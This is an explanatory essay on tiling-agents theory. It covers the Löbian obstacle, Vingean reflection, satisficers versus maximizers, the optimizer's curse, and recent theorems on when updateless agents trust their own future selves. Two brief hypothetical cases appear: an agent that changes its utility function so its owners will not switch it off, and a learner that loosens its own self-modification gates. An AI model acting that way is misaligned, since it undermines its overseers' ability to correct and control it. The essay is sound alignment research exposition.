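# Tiling for Expected Utility Maximizers: Can an Agent Trust Successors That Share Its Utility Function?

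## What did the 2013 tiling results prove, and where do they stop?

A tiling agent is one whose way of making decisions leads it to approve of building other agents that decide in the same way. The term comes from a small field between decision theory and mathematical logic that studies agents able to build successors. A successor may be a separate machine, but self-modification also counts as building one, because an agent that rewrites its code has in effect built a new agent and handed over its hardware. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Tiling agents theory* explains the name by comparing a line of such agents to tiles repeating across a plane.

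An agent that acts only on proofs needs a proof before it can approve building a successor, even a copy that wants exactly what it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the consequences of this requirement in a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Yudkowsky announced it on the forum LessWrong under the title *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The paper makes fair progress on proof-based agents but much less on expected utility maximizers, which take the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

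### An agent that acts only on proof

For simplicity, the basic model assumes a known, deterministic world, so each action has exactly one outcome and the agent has all the information it needs to work out what that outcome is. It also assumes that the agent is a goal satisficer, for which an outcome either meets the goal or doesn't.

To see the model at work, take two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, and let both start at 0. The target is a pair of numbers with sum 8 and product 12. Hitting the target pays 20, leaving both registers at 0 pays 0, and any other result pays −1000. (The answer is 2 and 6.)

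A parent agent wants to hand this job to a successor. Both reason in the same formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. S(x, y) means "x + y = 8 and x · y = 12", and □P means "T proves P". Each agent has one rule.

- The successor writes x and y into the registers only if T proves S(x, y).
- The parent builds the successor only if T proves that the registers will end up either on target or still at 0.

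The parent has no guarantee that the successor will find a proof, so the parent's rule allows for the harmless default. A successor that finds no proof leaves the registers alone.

To satisfy its rule, the parent has to get through the following argument inside T:

1. For all x and y, if the successor writes x and y, then □S(x, y).
2. For all x and y, if □S(x, y), then S(x, y).
3. So whatever the successor writes is on target, and if it writes nothing the registers stay at 0.

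The parent can verify line 1 by reading the successor's code, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by elementary reasoning. The argument therefore succeeds only if the parent can establish line 2, which requires trusting the successor's proofs. The parent must accept that, for any pair of numbers, if T proves the pair is on target, then it is on target.

With two registers, the parent could skip line 2 by working out what the successor will write. It would solve the equation, find 2 and 6, and prove directly that they fit. But then it would have done the successor's job, and there would be no point in building a successor. In the interesting cases, the successor will think of things the parent has not, so the parent must approve it without a list of the successor's moves.

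This requirement is the Vingean principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So programmers who want a machine that plays better than they do have to give up predicting its moves, but they can still be confident that it will win. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers gained that confidence by reasoning about how the program searched through possible games and concluding that it was trying to win and doing so effectively.

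A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a person with enough paper could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations by hand. That is true, but a player wouldn't have time to do so during a game, so the principle is about limited agents.

In the formal model, the principle means that the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers in the parent's reasoning, as Arbital puts it. The parent may reason that *for all* x and y, if the successor writes them, some consequence follows, but it may not start from the premise that the successor will write 2 and 6. Line 2 therefore has to be general, and this generality causes the parent's difficulty.

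### Löb's theorem and the shrinking chain

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about theories such as T, which are strong enough to express facts about their own proofs. In words: if a theory proves "if I prove P, then P is true", then the theory already proves P. In symbols:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

(The sign ⊢ means "proves".) By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this statement, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This seems odd at first, because we would expect any sane reasoner to trust its own proofs.

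To prove this, suppose T proves □P → P. A standard construction of Gödel's gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", that is, L ↔ (□L → P). The next steps can be carried out inside T. Assume □L. Then T proves □L → P, because L is equivalent to it. T also proves □L, because whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Together these give a proof of P in T. So □L → □P, and since □P → P, it follows that □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T therefore also proves □L, and from □L and □L → P it proves P.

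In the register example, line 2 covers every pair of numbers, including 3 and 5, which have the right sum but the wrong product. If T proved line 2, it would prove "if T proves that 3 and 5 are on target, then they are". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 3 and 5 are on target, and hence that 3 times 5 is 12. T also proves that 3 times 5 is 15, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove line 2, and the parent cannot rule out that its successor will "prove" that 3 and 5 are on target, write them down and get −1000.

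Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It has little to do with the successor being unreliable. If T is sound, the successor will never write 3 and 5. An outside observer who accepts the axioms of T can conclude this, but the parent can't because it can reason only within T.

An obvious repair is to give the parent a stronger theory. Let T₀ be the original theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P." A parent that reasons in T₁ can use these axioms to get line 2 when its successor reasons in T₀, so it can approve building that successor. But the successor then has the parent's original problem. It can't approve another agent that uses T₀, so it can only build one that uses a still weaker theory.

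One can add more layers at the top, so that T₂ justifies trust in T₁, T₃ justifies trust in T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with Tₙ can then have only n generations of successors, each with one layer of trust fewer than its parent. This is close to absurd for an agent that modifies itself, because it would lose some of its mathematical strength each time it changed its code, however trivial the change, and would have to decide before the first change how many it would ever make. Nor is this tiling, which requires the successor to have the same design, since each agent in the chain is weaker than the one before.

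The paper finds ways around the obstacle. One is an endless descending sequence of theories in which each justifies trusting the next, so no agent ever reaches the bottom. Another, devised by the logician Benja Fallenstein, adds to the theory a number κ whose value is left unspecified. κ stands roughly for the amount of trust remaining, and a parent accepts its successor's theorems with κ − 1 in place of κ. Because κ has no stated value, each generation can use a theory with the same wording as its parent's. These constructions show that the obstacle does not make self-trust impossible. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nonetheless call them implausible as foundations, which is understandable because the parent needed a good reason to trust reasoning like its own, and an unspecified κ does not seem to provide one.

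### Where the model gives out

So far nothing has been uncertain. In a modified version of the register example, the parent can choose between two successors. The first hits the target with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, and if either fails, the registers stay at 0. Their expected utilities are 18 and 12, so the first is the better one to build.

The parent's rule can't reach that verdict. Neither successor will provably hit the target, but both will provably end either on target or at the harmless default, so the rule approves both and can't rank them. Now suppose that a failure loses 10 units of utility. The expected utilities become 17 and 8, so both successors are still well worth building, but the rule rejects both because neither comes with a proof that nothing will go wrong. The rule can only approve or reject a successor, and it rejects every one that carries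 any risk of a bad result.

A maximizer has to rank its options even when its goal is strictly yes-or-no, so this gap doesn't come from payoffs having several levels. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. In an uncertain world, this agent prefers a plan that works with probability 0.9999 to one that works with probability 0.999, and a slightly better plan could displace any plan it has.

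Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge this in the abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where they describe an extension to probability and expected utility as "very crude" and say that the search for "a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents remains open".

An expected utility satisficer keeps the pass-or-fail form but applies it to expected utility, approving any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. In the version where failure is harmless, the two successors have expected utilities of 18 and 12, so both pass a threshold of 10. A satisficer can approve a successor of its own design, because it only needs to expect that successor to reach the threshold.

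The satisficer will also approve of many other things. Arbital's *Reflective stability* uses this case to separate two properties. A design is reflectively consistent if an agent of that design approves of successors like itself, and reflectively stable if the agent approves *only* of successors like itself. The satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it may also approve of a maximizer. If a maximizing version of the agent would reach the threshold, then turning into that version is an acceptable option. So a proof that satisficers tile shows that the satisficer may stay a satisficer, but not that it will.

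Satisficers also waste utility, as Arbital's *Other-izing* points out. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, policy X has expected utility 0.98 and policy Y has expected utility 0. The satisficer is as content with X alone as with any mixture of the two that stays above the threshold, so it would accept about a 3 percent chance of Y. The same entry considers the meliorizer, an agent that keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. Meliorizers can approve of becoming other meliorizers, but they don't appear to be stable either, since becoming a maximizer might well count as an improvement. Arbital lists it as an open problem to find another rule that suits an agent with limited computing power and is at least reflectively consistent.

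Work on proof-based agents after 2013 was still about conditions that an action either meets or doesn't. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, builds on a result he obtained with Fallenstein and shows that a meliorizer can tile when its environment is a certain kind of causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which. Utilities come in degrees there, but approval is still pass or fail, because the agent needs a proof that the proposed change meets the standard set by what it would otherwise do. An agent that could build either of our two successors might find that each is better than building neither, but that alone would not give it a reason to build the first rather than the second.

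A 2017 post by Vladimir Slepnev, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, reduces the matter to a toy case in which a program answers yes or no when offered another program as its successor. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, also works with a proof-based agent, one that must decide whether to leave future decisions to a copy of itself. Payor suggests that the agent try to prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly. This helps because the parent can establish, at line 2 of its argument, that its successor will act only with a proof in hand. The parent can't get from "there will be a proof" to "it will be true", but an agent that asks only for the proof doesn't need to. Payor credits the idea to a forum comment from some thirteen years earlier. The condition still treats an action as either safe or unsafe,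 so it gives an agent no way to weigh a 0.9 against a 0.6.

Later writers on the probabilistic case describe the earlier literature similarly. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* says the field has a decent understanding of proof-based agents that pursue a goal through a finite chain of successors, but calls the probabilistic setting "far less explored". In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe tiling as historically a study of logical agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion. They then turn to agents that maximize expected utility.

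## Why is it not enough that a maximizer wants its utility maximized?

An expected utility maximizer might seem to need no special theory of trust, because it judges building a successor as it judges any other option, by its present utility function. A successor with a different utility function will usually bring about less of what the parent wants, so the parent will build one that shares its own.

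*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this argument. In its model, an agent acts in the world at each step and also picks the policy (its complete rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that it will have at the next step. Each step yields between 0 and 1 unit of utility and counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a fixed number below 1. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which an agent reaches by getting 1 at every step forever.

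Whether the agent keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates a future in which that function has changed. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns utility by winning. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It enters the command, because its later self will score every position at 1, for a total of 10.
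- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would still be choosing the moves. It sees no difference between entering the command and not entering it, so it may do so by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the changed agent will choose the moves. It foresees a player that doesn't mind losing, and it leaves the command alone.

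By the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so this flaw makes the new policy's expected utility lower than the original's, and the agent doesn't switch. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues read his result as showing only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, while theirs rules out harmful changes under every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

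The theorem also assumes that the modification itself affects neither the agent's utility nor what it expects to observe. This excludes some realistic cases. For example, if the chess agent's owners read its code and will switch it off unless its utility function also rewards politeness, the agent may win more games by changing that function.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. I think this is the result's main limitation for our purposes.

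The realistic value of a successor is defined as the expected utility of what that successor will do. To compute it, the parent has to work out how the successor would respond to every possible sequence of observations, like the parent in the register example that solves the equation itself and finds 2 and 6. The model doesn't limit the agent's computing power, so the Vingean principle never applies. The agent also knows exactly what each modification will do to it, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues want later work to relax.

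A shared utility function also leaves the rest of the successor's design open. Some learning agents occasionally take a random action so they don't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that this exploration typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself into one that never explores. That rewrite keeps the utility function but changes how the agent makes decisions, which is what tiling concerns.

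The guarantee also weakens badly if the agent's choices are even slightly imperfect. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. In the worst case, such an agent faces a loss at step t of ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent risks losing 0.01 out of a possible 10 at the first step, about 1 by step 45, and the full 10 from step 67 on.

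The growth comes from discounting. At the first step, the agent discounts a loss 66 steps away to about a thousandth of its size, so an agent that overlooks differences of 0.01 can overlook a change to its code that will eventually ruin it. Errors of knowledge don't cause this growth. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 however long it runs, because it never accepts a change that its own utility function rates as worse. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimizer will decay this way. But they do show that we can't safely treat a nearly perfect maximizer as if it were the agent in the theorem.

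An agent that measures its utility on limited evidence faces a further problem. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its utility at once. Suppose it sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. Raising the degree never worsens the best available fit to the data and often improves it, so a learner whose utility function rewards fit can keep choosing higher degrees. But a polynomial of degree 9 can reproduce any labeling of ten points, even a random one, so its perfect fit to those points is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly.

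Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. They consider the set of all rules the learner could ever reach by modifying itself. If that set has a finite VC dimension, enough data will let the learner come close to the best rule in it, whatever the source of the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, no amount of data guarantees this for every source.

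The utility in this model is a score that the agent computes from its evidence. The result shows that an agent's measure of its own improvement can rise while its ability to learn gets worse. This isn't a case against maximizing expected utility as such, because an agent with correct expectations about its future would count the damage to its learning against the change and might well reject it.

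Wang and colleagues propose two gates for self-modification. A change must lower the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep the learner inside a family of rules with a capped VC dimension. With suitable margins, each accepted change very probably lowers the true error. But a learner that can edit the gates may gain utility by loosening them, so the gates need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress.

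### Proving that one action beats another

One response is to demand a proof that the successor will choose well. This is easy to set up for a satisficer. Fallenstein (2013) notes in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that the satisficer's threshold can serve as the goal in the 2013 formalism.

Comparing actions is harder. Fallenstein's meliorizer has a fallback action, which it takes unless it proves within a time limit that some other action yields more utility. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, its utility is the number of dollars it gets, and its fallback is to take the $10. The obvious rule tells it to take the $5 if it can prove both "if I take the $5, I get m" and "if I take the $10, I get n" for some numbers with m greater than n, but this rule fails.

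1. Suppose the agent proves "if I take the $5, I get 5" and "if I take the $10, I get 1".
2. Since 5 is more than 1, its rule makes it take the $5.
3. It therefore doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement with a false first half is true whatever its second half, so "if I take the $10, I get 1" is true.
4. "If I take the $5, I get 5" is true as well. The agent has proved nothing false, and it has walked away from $5.

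Such a proof does exist. The steps above show that if the agent can prove the two statements, they are true, and the agent's theory can prove this conditional from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves the two statements themselves, so a meliorizer that searches long enough will take the $5. Slepnev had already constructed a maximizer that fails this way, and Fallenstein says the construction is easy to adapt.

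A satisficer avoids the problem because it needs a proof only about the action it goes on to take, and for that action the "if" clause is true. An agent that ranks its options also needs to know what the other options would have led to.

The agents in Soares's causal graphs make the comparison differently. They ask what expected utility results from *setting* the agent's node in the graph to a given action. Setting the node to "take the $10" yields 10 even if the agent in fact takes the $5, so a false "if" can't decide the matter. This helps only an agent that already has the right causal graph, but with one in hand, a meliorizer can approve another meliorizer. The parent must prove four things in its theory T:

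- Whatever the successor observes, it either takes its own fallback action or has a proof, in its theory T′, that its action has at least as much expected utility as that fallback.
- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good in expectation as the parent's fallback action.
- What T′ proves about such comparisons is true.
- The parent's action will in fact install the successor's program.

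For any observation, the successor will either use its fallback or act on a proof that something else is at least as good. The parent trusts T′, so it can conclude that the successor does at least as well as the successor's fallback. Averaging over observations, weighted by probability, gives the same conclusion for the successor's whole policy. The parent already knows that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's own, so it may build the successor without predicting any particular action.

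Soares also weakens the requirement that installation be certain. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 10 and the successor's is worth 14, while a failed installation is worth 0. With a 20 percent chance of failure, the parent can count on at least 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 and may go ahead. At 40 percent, the guaranteed value falls to 8.4, which is below the parent's fallback, so this argument no longer works. Soares gives Botworld, a simulated grid world of programmable robots, as an environment where an agent that knows the rules can prove what it needs.

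Trust in T′ is the hard premise to justify, because the Löbian obstacle returns there. Even with that premise, the proof compares the successor only with the fallback, which is not enough for a maximizer.

### Maximizing at every stage

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason in probabilities, but according to Demski and colleagues he gave no positive tiling result. Yudkowsky looked for one in *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers*, a report on work from a May 2014 workshop. MIRI's *New report* describes the set-up as a maximizer that faces a series of choices and replaces itself with a successor at each time step. The group looked for conditions under which it would pick another maximizer. They analyzed one candidate condition and found that maximizing at each stage was not optimal, because of the "Optimizer's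 Curse".

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high.

Here is a small example of how this can turn a parent against a maximizing successor. The successor will choose between a sure option, which it knows is worth 0.3, and a noisy option, which is actually worth 0. Its estimate of the noisy option's value is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the estimate is correct on average.

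A successor that trusts its raw estimates takes the noisy option half the time, getting 0, and the sure option the other half, getting 0.3. It averages 0.15, though its estimates lead it to expect 0.65. A successor that always takes the sure option gets 0.3. Both have the parent's utility function, but a parent that knows these facts will build the one that doesn't maximize its raw estimates.

To get around the curse, the workshop group devised a function η that should allow maximizers to tile. MIRI's abstract calls the function "extremely artificial", and the group was still looking for the necessary and sufficient condition.

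The problem disappears if the parent accepts the successor's estimates as correct expectations. Suppose the noisy option really is worth either +1 or −1, with equal chance, and the successor finds out which. The parent still values this option at 0 on average. But a successor that takes the option with the higher estimate now gets 1 half the time and 0.3 the other half, for an average of 0.65. Always taking the sure option still yields 0.3, so the parent prefers the maximizer.

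The same reasoning works for any number of options. Suppose that if the parent knew all the successor's estimates, it would expect each option to be worth exactly what the successor estimates. Then whatever rule the successor uses to choose, the parent expects it to get, on average, its estimate for the option it picks. No rule can do better than picking the option with the highest estimate, so the parent can approve the maximizer without knowing which option it will pick.

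The original successor failed this condition because it treated its estimates as accurate. If it knew how noisy they were, it would correct estimates of both +1 and −1 to 0 and take the sure option. It would still be a maximizer, and the parent would not object to its choice.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose the parent thinks the estimates are twice as extreme as they should be, so that +1 really means 0.5 and −1 means −0.5. If the alternative is a sure option worth 0.3, taking the option with the higher estimate averages 0.4, and no other rule does better, because the exaggeration never changes which option looks best. If the sure option is worth 0.6, the exaggeration sometimes does change which looks best. The raw maximizer then averages 0.55, and the parent would prefer a successor that always takes the 0.6. Whether an error matters therefore depends on the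 other options available, which may be one reason an exact condition is hard to find.

An agent can accept its later estimates in this way if it expects only to gather evidence and update on it by the rules of probability, because its present expectation is the average of the expectations it may later have. It is less clear why a parent should accept the estimates of a successor whose reasoning it can't follow. In their theorems for updateless agents, Demski and colleagues explicitly assume a related kind of trust, which they call Faith in Joint Argmax.

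## What do the 2025 theorems for updateless agents prove?

The register example shows how an agent that reasons in probabilities can escape the Löbian obstacle, as Armstrong observed. In that example, the parent could not accept the sentence "if T proves that 3 and 5 are on target, then they are".

Replacing "T proves" with "I give a probability of at least 99 percent to" changes the result. The agent can prove that 3 times 5 is not 12, so it can also prove that it gives a probability close to 0 to the claim that 3 times 5 is 12. The sentence "if I give this claim at least 99 percent, then it is true" therefore has a false first half, which makes the whole sentence true. The agent can accept it and still deny that 3 times 5 is 12. T can't prove that the first half of its own version is false, because a consistent theory of its kind can't prove that it will never prove a falsehood.

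Löb's own argument fails because it requires such an agent to know its own probabilities exactly. The agent knows them only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

This removes an obstacle but doesn't give a reason for trust. Demski and colleagues took it as a sign that tiling results might be much simpler for agents that reason in probabilities, and they set out to prove some. They define one agent as trusting another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. An "agent" here means an agent at a single moment of decision, so the two can be the same machine at different times. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for partners on the project, says people usually imagine them this way. The two can also be a person and an AI system. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications, and it is a weak notion, since an agent that is indifferent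 between modifying the other and leaving it alone counts as trusting it.

### Choosing by the prior

The theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An ordinary maximizer updates its beliefs on what it observes and then picks the best action, while a UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

The standard example of the difference is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100 if you would have handed over the $10 on heads, and otherwise nothing. If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. A UDT agent pays, because before the flip a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0.

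This matters for tiling because, before the flip, the updating agent also prefers the $45. If it can rewrite itself then, it will become an agent that pays. It does not trust its unmodified later self, even though that self would have the same utility function and correct beliefs about the coin. Intuitively, UDT does not need such a rewrite, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem proving this.

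They treat two versions of the theory. Let p be the agent's prior beliefs, u its utility, π* its actual policy and E the expected value. UDT 1.0 picks one response at a time. On observing o, it chooses from the actions Aₒ available there:

π*(o) = argmax over a in Aₒ of E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, picks a whole policy from the set Π of all policies:

π* = argmax over π in Π of E_p(u | π* = π)

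Both formulas take the expectation under p, without updating on o. The condition "π*(o) = a" is a sentence in the agent's thinking, roughly "I do a when I see o".

### Theorem 1: choosing everything at once

Any tiling theorem needs a fairness assumption, since an environment could punish agents that tile. A fair environment can punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++.

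To make this precise, Demski and colleagues pair each self-modifying action with a version that only looks the same. For example, a robot might take a soldering iron to its own circuits or merely pretend to. Each self-modifying policy then has an *effective* policy, in which the agent pretends to make each change and afterwards behaves as the change would have made it behave. Policy Fairness is the condition that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

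The first theorem is that, given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof takes two lines. Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that contains no self-modification, has the same expected utility by Policy Fairness, and was already among the agent's options. So no self-modifying policy can have higher expected utility than all the others.

The assumption excludes the chess agent whose owners read its code, since that agent gains by having different code and not by playing differently. It also excludes changing a program to reach the same answers faster, which is one of the most common reasons to change one.

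Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying" for another reason. Under the Vingean principle, an agent should be able to trust a successor that still has thinking to do, but a UDT 1.1 agent settles all its responses in one computation and leaves no later decisions to trust. A powerful agent also could not work this way. With only two possible actions and twenty possible observations, it would have to compare about a million policies before doing anything.

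### Theorem 2: one response at a time

UDT 1.0 looks more promising because an agent using it chooses each response while uncertain about its other responses. But this uncertainty also causes problems, for example in a game with two buttons.

An agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the press, and then chooses a button to press again. It knows which press it is making. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability it assigns to the other press being green. Green is then worth $10q and red $5(1 − q), so the agent picks red whenever q is below 1/3. At q = 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4.

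Suppose the agent also has a third option at the first press, which is to press green and rewrite the response at the second press to green. The agent takes this option because it is worth $10, so UDT 1.0 does not tile here.

The same problem arises for an agent that would do the right thing without a rewrite. At q = 0.8, green is worth $8 and red $1, so the agent would press green both times anyway. But it isn't certain of this, and the rewrite is still worth $10, so it still wants to constrain itself.

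The second theorem therefore adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's actions, judged on its own, is at least as good as the action the agent takes in the same situation. The assumption fails in the button game with q = 0.2, because pressing green twice is the better policy but the agent judges each green press to be worse than red.

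If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is as good overall as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation is then at least as good as the self-modifying action. The effective policy's action involves no self-modification, so this contradicts the assumed strict preference.

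The proof uses Policy Coordination only once, to compare the agent's actual policy with the same policy minus the self-modification. For that pair, the assumption is that the agent judges leaving itself alone to be at least as good as modifying itself, which is nearly the conclusion. Demski and colleagues make much the same complaint, that their agent trusts itself because they assumed it thinks its decisions are good, and that the proof doesn't depend on how it makes them.

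### Theorem 3: reasoning about one's own rule

The third theorem tries to derive the trust from the agent's knowledge of its own decision rule. It makes five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes exactly one policy-point, meaning one response to one observation. It can't change the response that it is itself part of, and it can't install a further self-modification.
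- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying yourself so that you will do f later is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify yourself, given that you were going to do f anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. If the agent knows only that it will later do *whatever belongs to the best pair*, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew which action that was.
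- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action which is best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will later do whatever UDT 1.0 picks. It need not know what that will be.

In the proof, let V(a, b) be the utility the agent expects, by its prior, if it does a now and b later, and let V(a) be the utility it expects if it does a now and leaves the later choice alone. Let m be a self-modifying action that forces f later, and let m̂ be the pretend version of m. An action is plain if it involves no self-modification.

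1. V(m) = V(m̂, f). This is Fine-Grained Fairness, and Limited Self-Modification ensures that there is only one forced response to list.
2. V(m̂, f) is at most the highest V(a, f) for any plain action a, because m̂ is itself a plain action.
3. That is at most the highest V(a, b) for any plain a and any b, because f is one of the possible choices of b.
4. That is at most the highest V(a, *the later action in the best pair*), by Faith in Joint Argmax. Until now the formulas have named the later action, and from here on they only describe it.
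5. That equals the highest V(a, *the later action that is best on its own*), by Action Coordination.
6. That equals the highest V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent already knows that it will do what is best on its own, so the condition tells it nothing new.

So V(m) is at most the highest V(a), and some plain action is at least as good as the modification.

The agent now has a reason to leave its later self alone, namely that its later self will follow a rule that picks good actions. It also reasons about its later self's choice by description, as the Vingean principle requires. Action Coordination still excludes the button game at q = 0.2, where red is best on its own but green belongs to the best pair. However, it is weaker than the assumption in an earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix. The earlier assumption is that learning about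 one response never changes which action is best at another. An agent that is certain it will press green the second time satisfies Action Coordination, but the earlier version doesn't cover it, because it would switch its first press to red if it learned that the second was red.

### Knowing how good a choice will be

Step 4 is the weak point. Suppose only the later choice matters, and the agent's expected utility is 6 if it does L later and 4 if it does R. Its rule will lead it to pick L, but the agent hasn't worked that out yet and gives each option an even chance, so it expects 5 from leaving the choice alone. A rewrite that forces L is worth 6, so the agent prefers the rewrite.

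The other four assumptions can all hold in this case. Only Faith in Joint Argmax rules it out, because it requires the agent to expect at least 6 from "whatever my rule picks". Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent does not have to know its future action, but its estimate of that action's value must be as good as if it did. The optimizer's curse gives an agent with noisy estimates a reason to doubt this.

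The word "almost" may be too weak. An average of 6 and 4 is 6 only if the 4 has no weight, so an agent whose expectations average in the ordinary way must give R a probability of zero. The same holds for any finite number of options. By Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it will do what belongs to the best pair. Its expected utility from leaving the choice alone is therefore an average over the later actions it still considers possible. Faith in Joint Argmax requires that average to match the best pair's value, so the agent can be unsure of its later choice only among options that it values equally. This differs greatly from the case of a parent who trusts a successor because the successor will work out something new.

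The theorem also has a technical gap, because its assumptions refer to the agent's expectations about its own expectations, and a probability distribution that describes itself can lead to paradox. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a framework in 2013 that avoids this, and Demski and colleagues say that using it would improve the theorem. But no real computer could implement that framework, so the improved theorem would still not describe an agent anyone could build.

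### How much self-modification the theorem covers

The theorems prove that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It may be indifferent, in which case it could still do so. For instance, under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent is indifferent between staying as it is and replacing itself with a fixed table of the same responses. In Arbital's terms, the theorems concern reflective consistency, not reflective stability.

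The limit to one policy-point is more serious, since almost any real change to a program alters many responses at once. A button game with three presses shows why the limit can't simply be dropped. The agent gets $10 if all three presses are green, $5 if all are red, and nothing otherwise, and it is certain that the other two presses will be red. Red is best on its own and also belongs to the best pair, so the choice between red and green satisfies Action Coordination. Pressing green and rewriting one other press to green would yield nothing, so the agent doesn't want that modification. But pressing green and rewriting both other presses to green would yield $10 instead of $5, so the agent would do that. A theorem that allowed larger rewrites would need an assumption about coordination among more than two choices.

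Demski and colleagues expect that the restriction can be weakened significantly, but doubt that it can be removed for agents that learn. If a modification changes infinitely many responses, no agent can ever have seen all its consequences. Their formalism also treats every modification as certain to work, an assumption that Soares's meliorizers did not need.

None of the theorems models a separate successor either. Their definition of trust allows for one, but every expectation in the proofs uses the same prior p, and the earlier and later decisions belong to one agent with one set of beliefs. An agent that builds a successor has to judge a machine whose probabilities may differ from its own, and Theorem 3 doesn't address that case.

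Demski later wrote another manuscript, "Communication & Trust", dated September 16, 2025. According to notes Demski posted online under the name abramdemski (2025), it grew out of a conference talk on the tiling work. There, Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical inductors, suggested that "communication" between instances of UDT might improve the theorems. Demski discarded a first proof sketch, which turned out to be wrong, and then several drafts of a formal version.

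The two-press game illustrates why communication might help. Suppose the agent can leave itself a note, but only after pressing green. If it finds the note at the second press, it knows that green is worth $10 and red nothing, whatever it believed beforehand about its other press. An agent that foresees this will press green and leave the note, so it no longer needs to rewrite anything.

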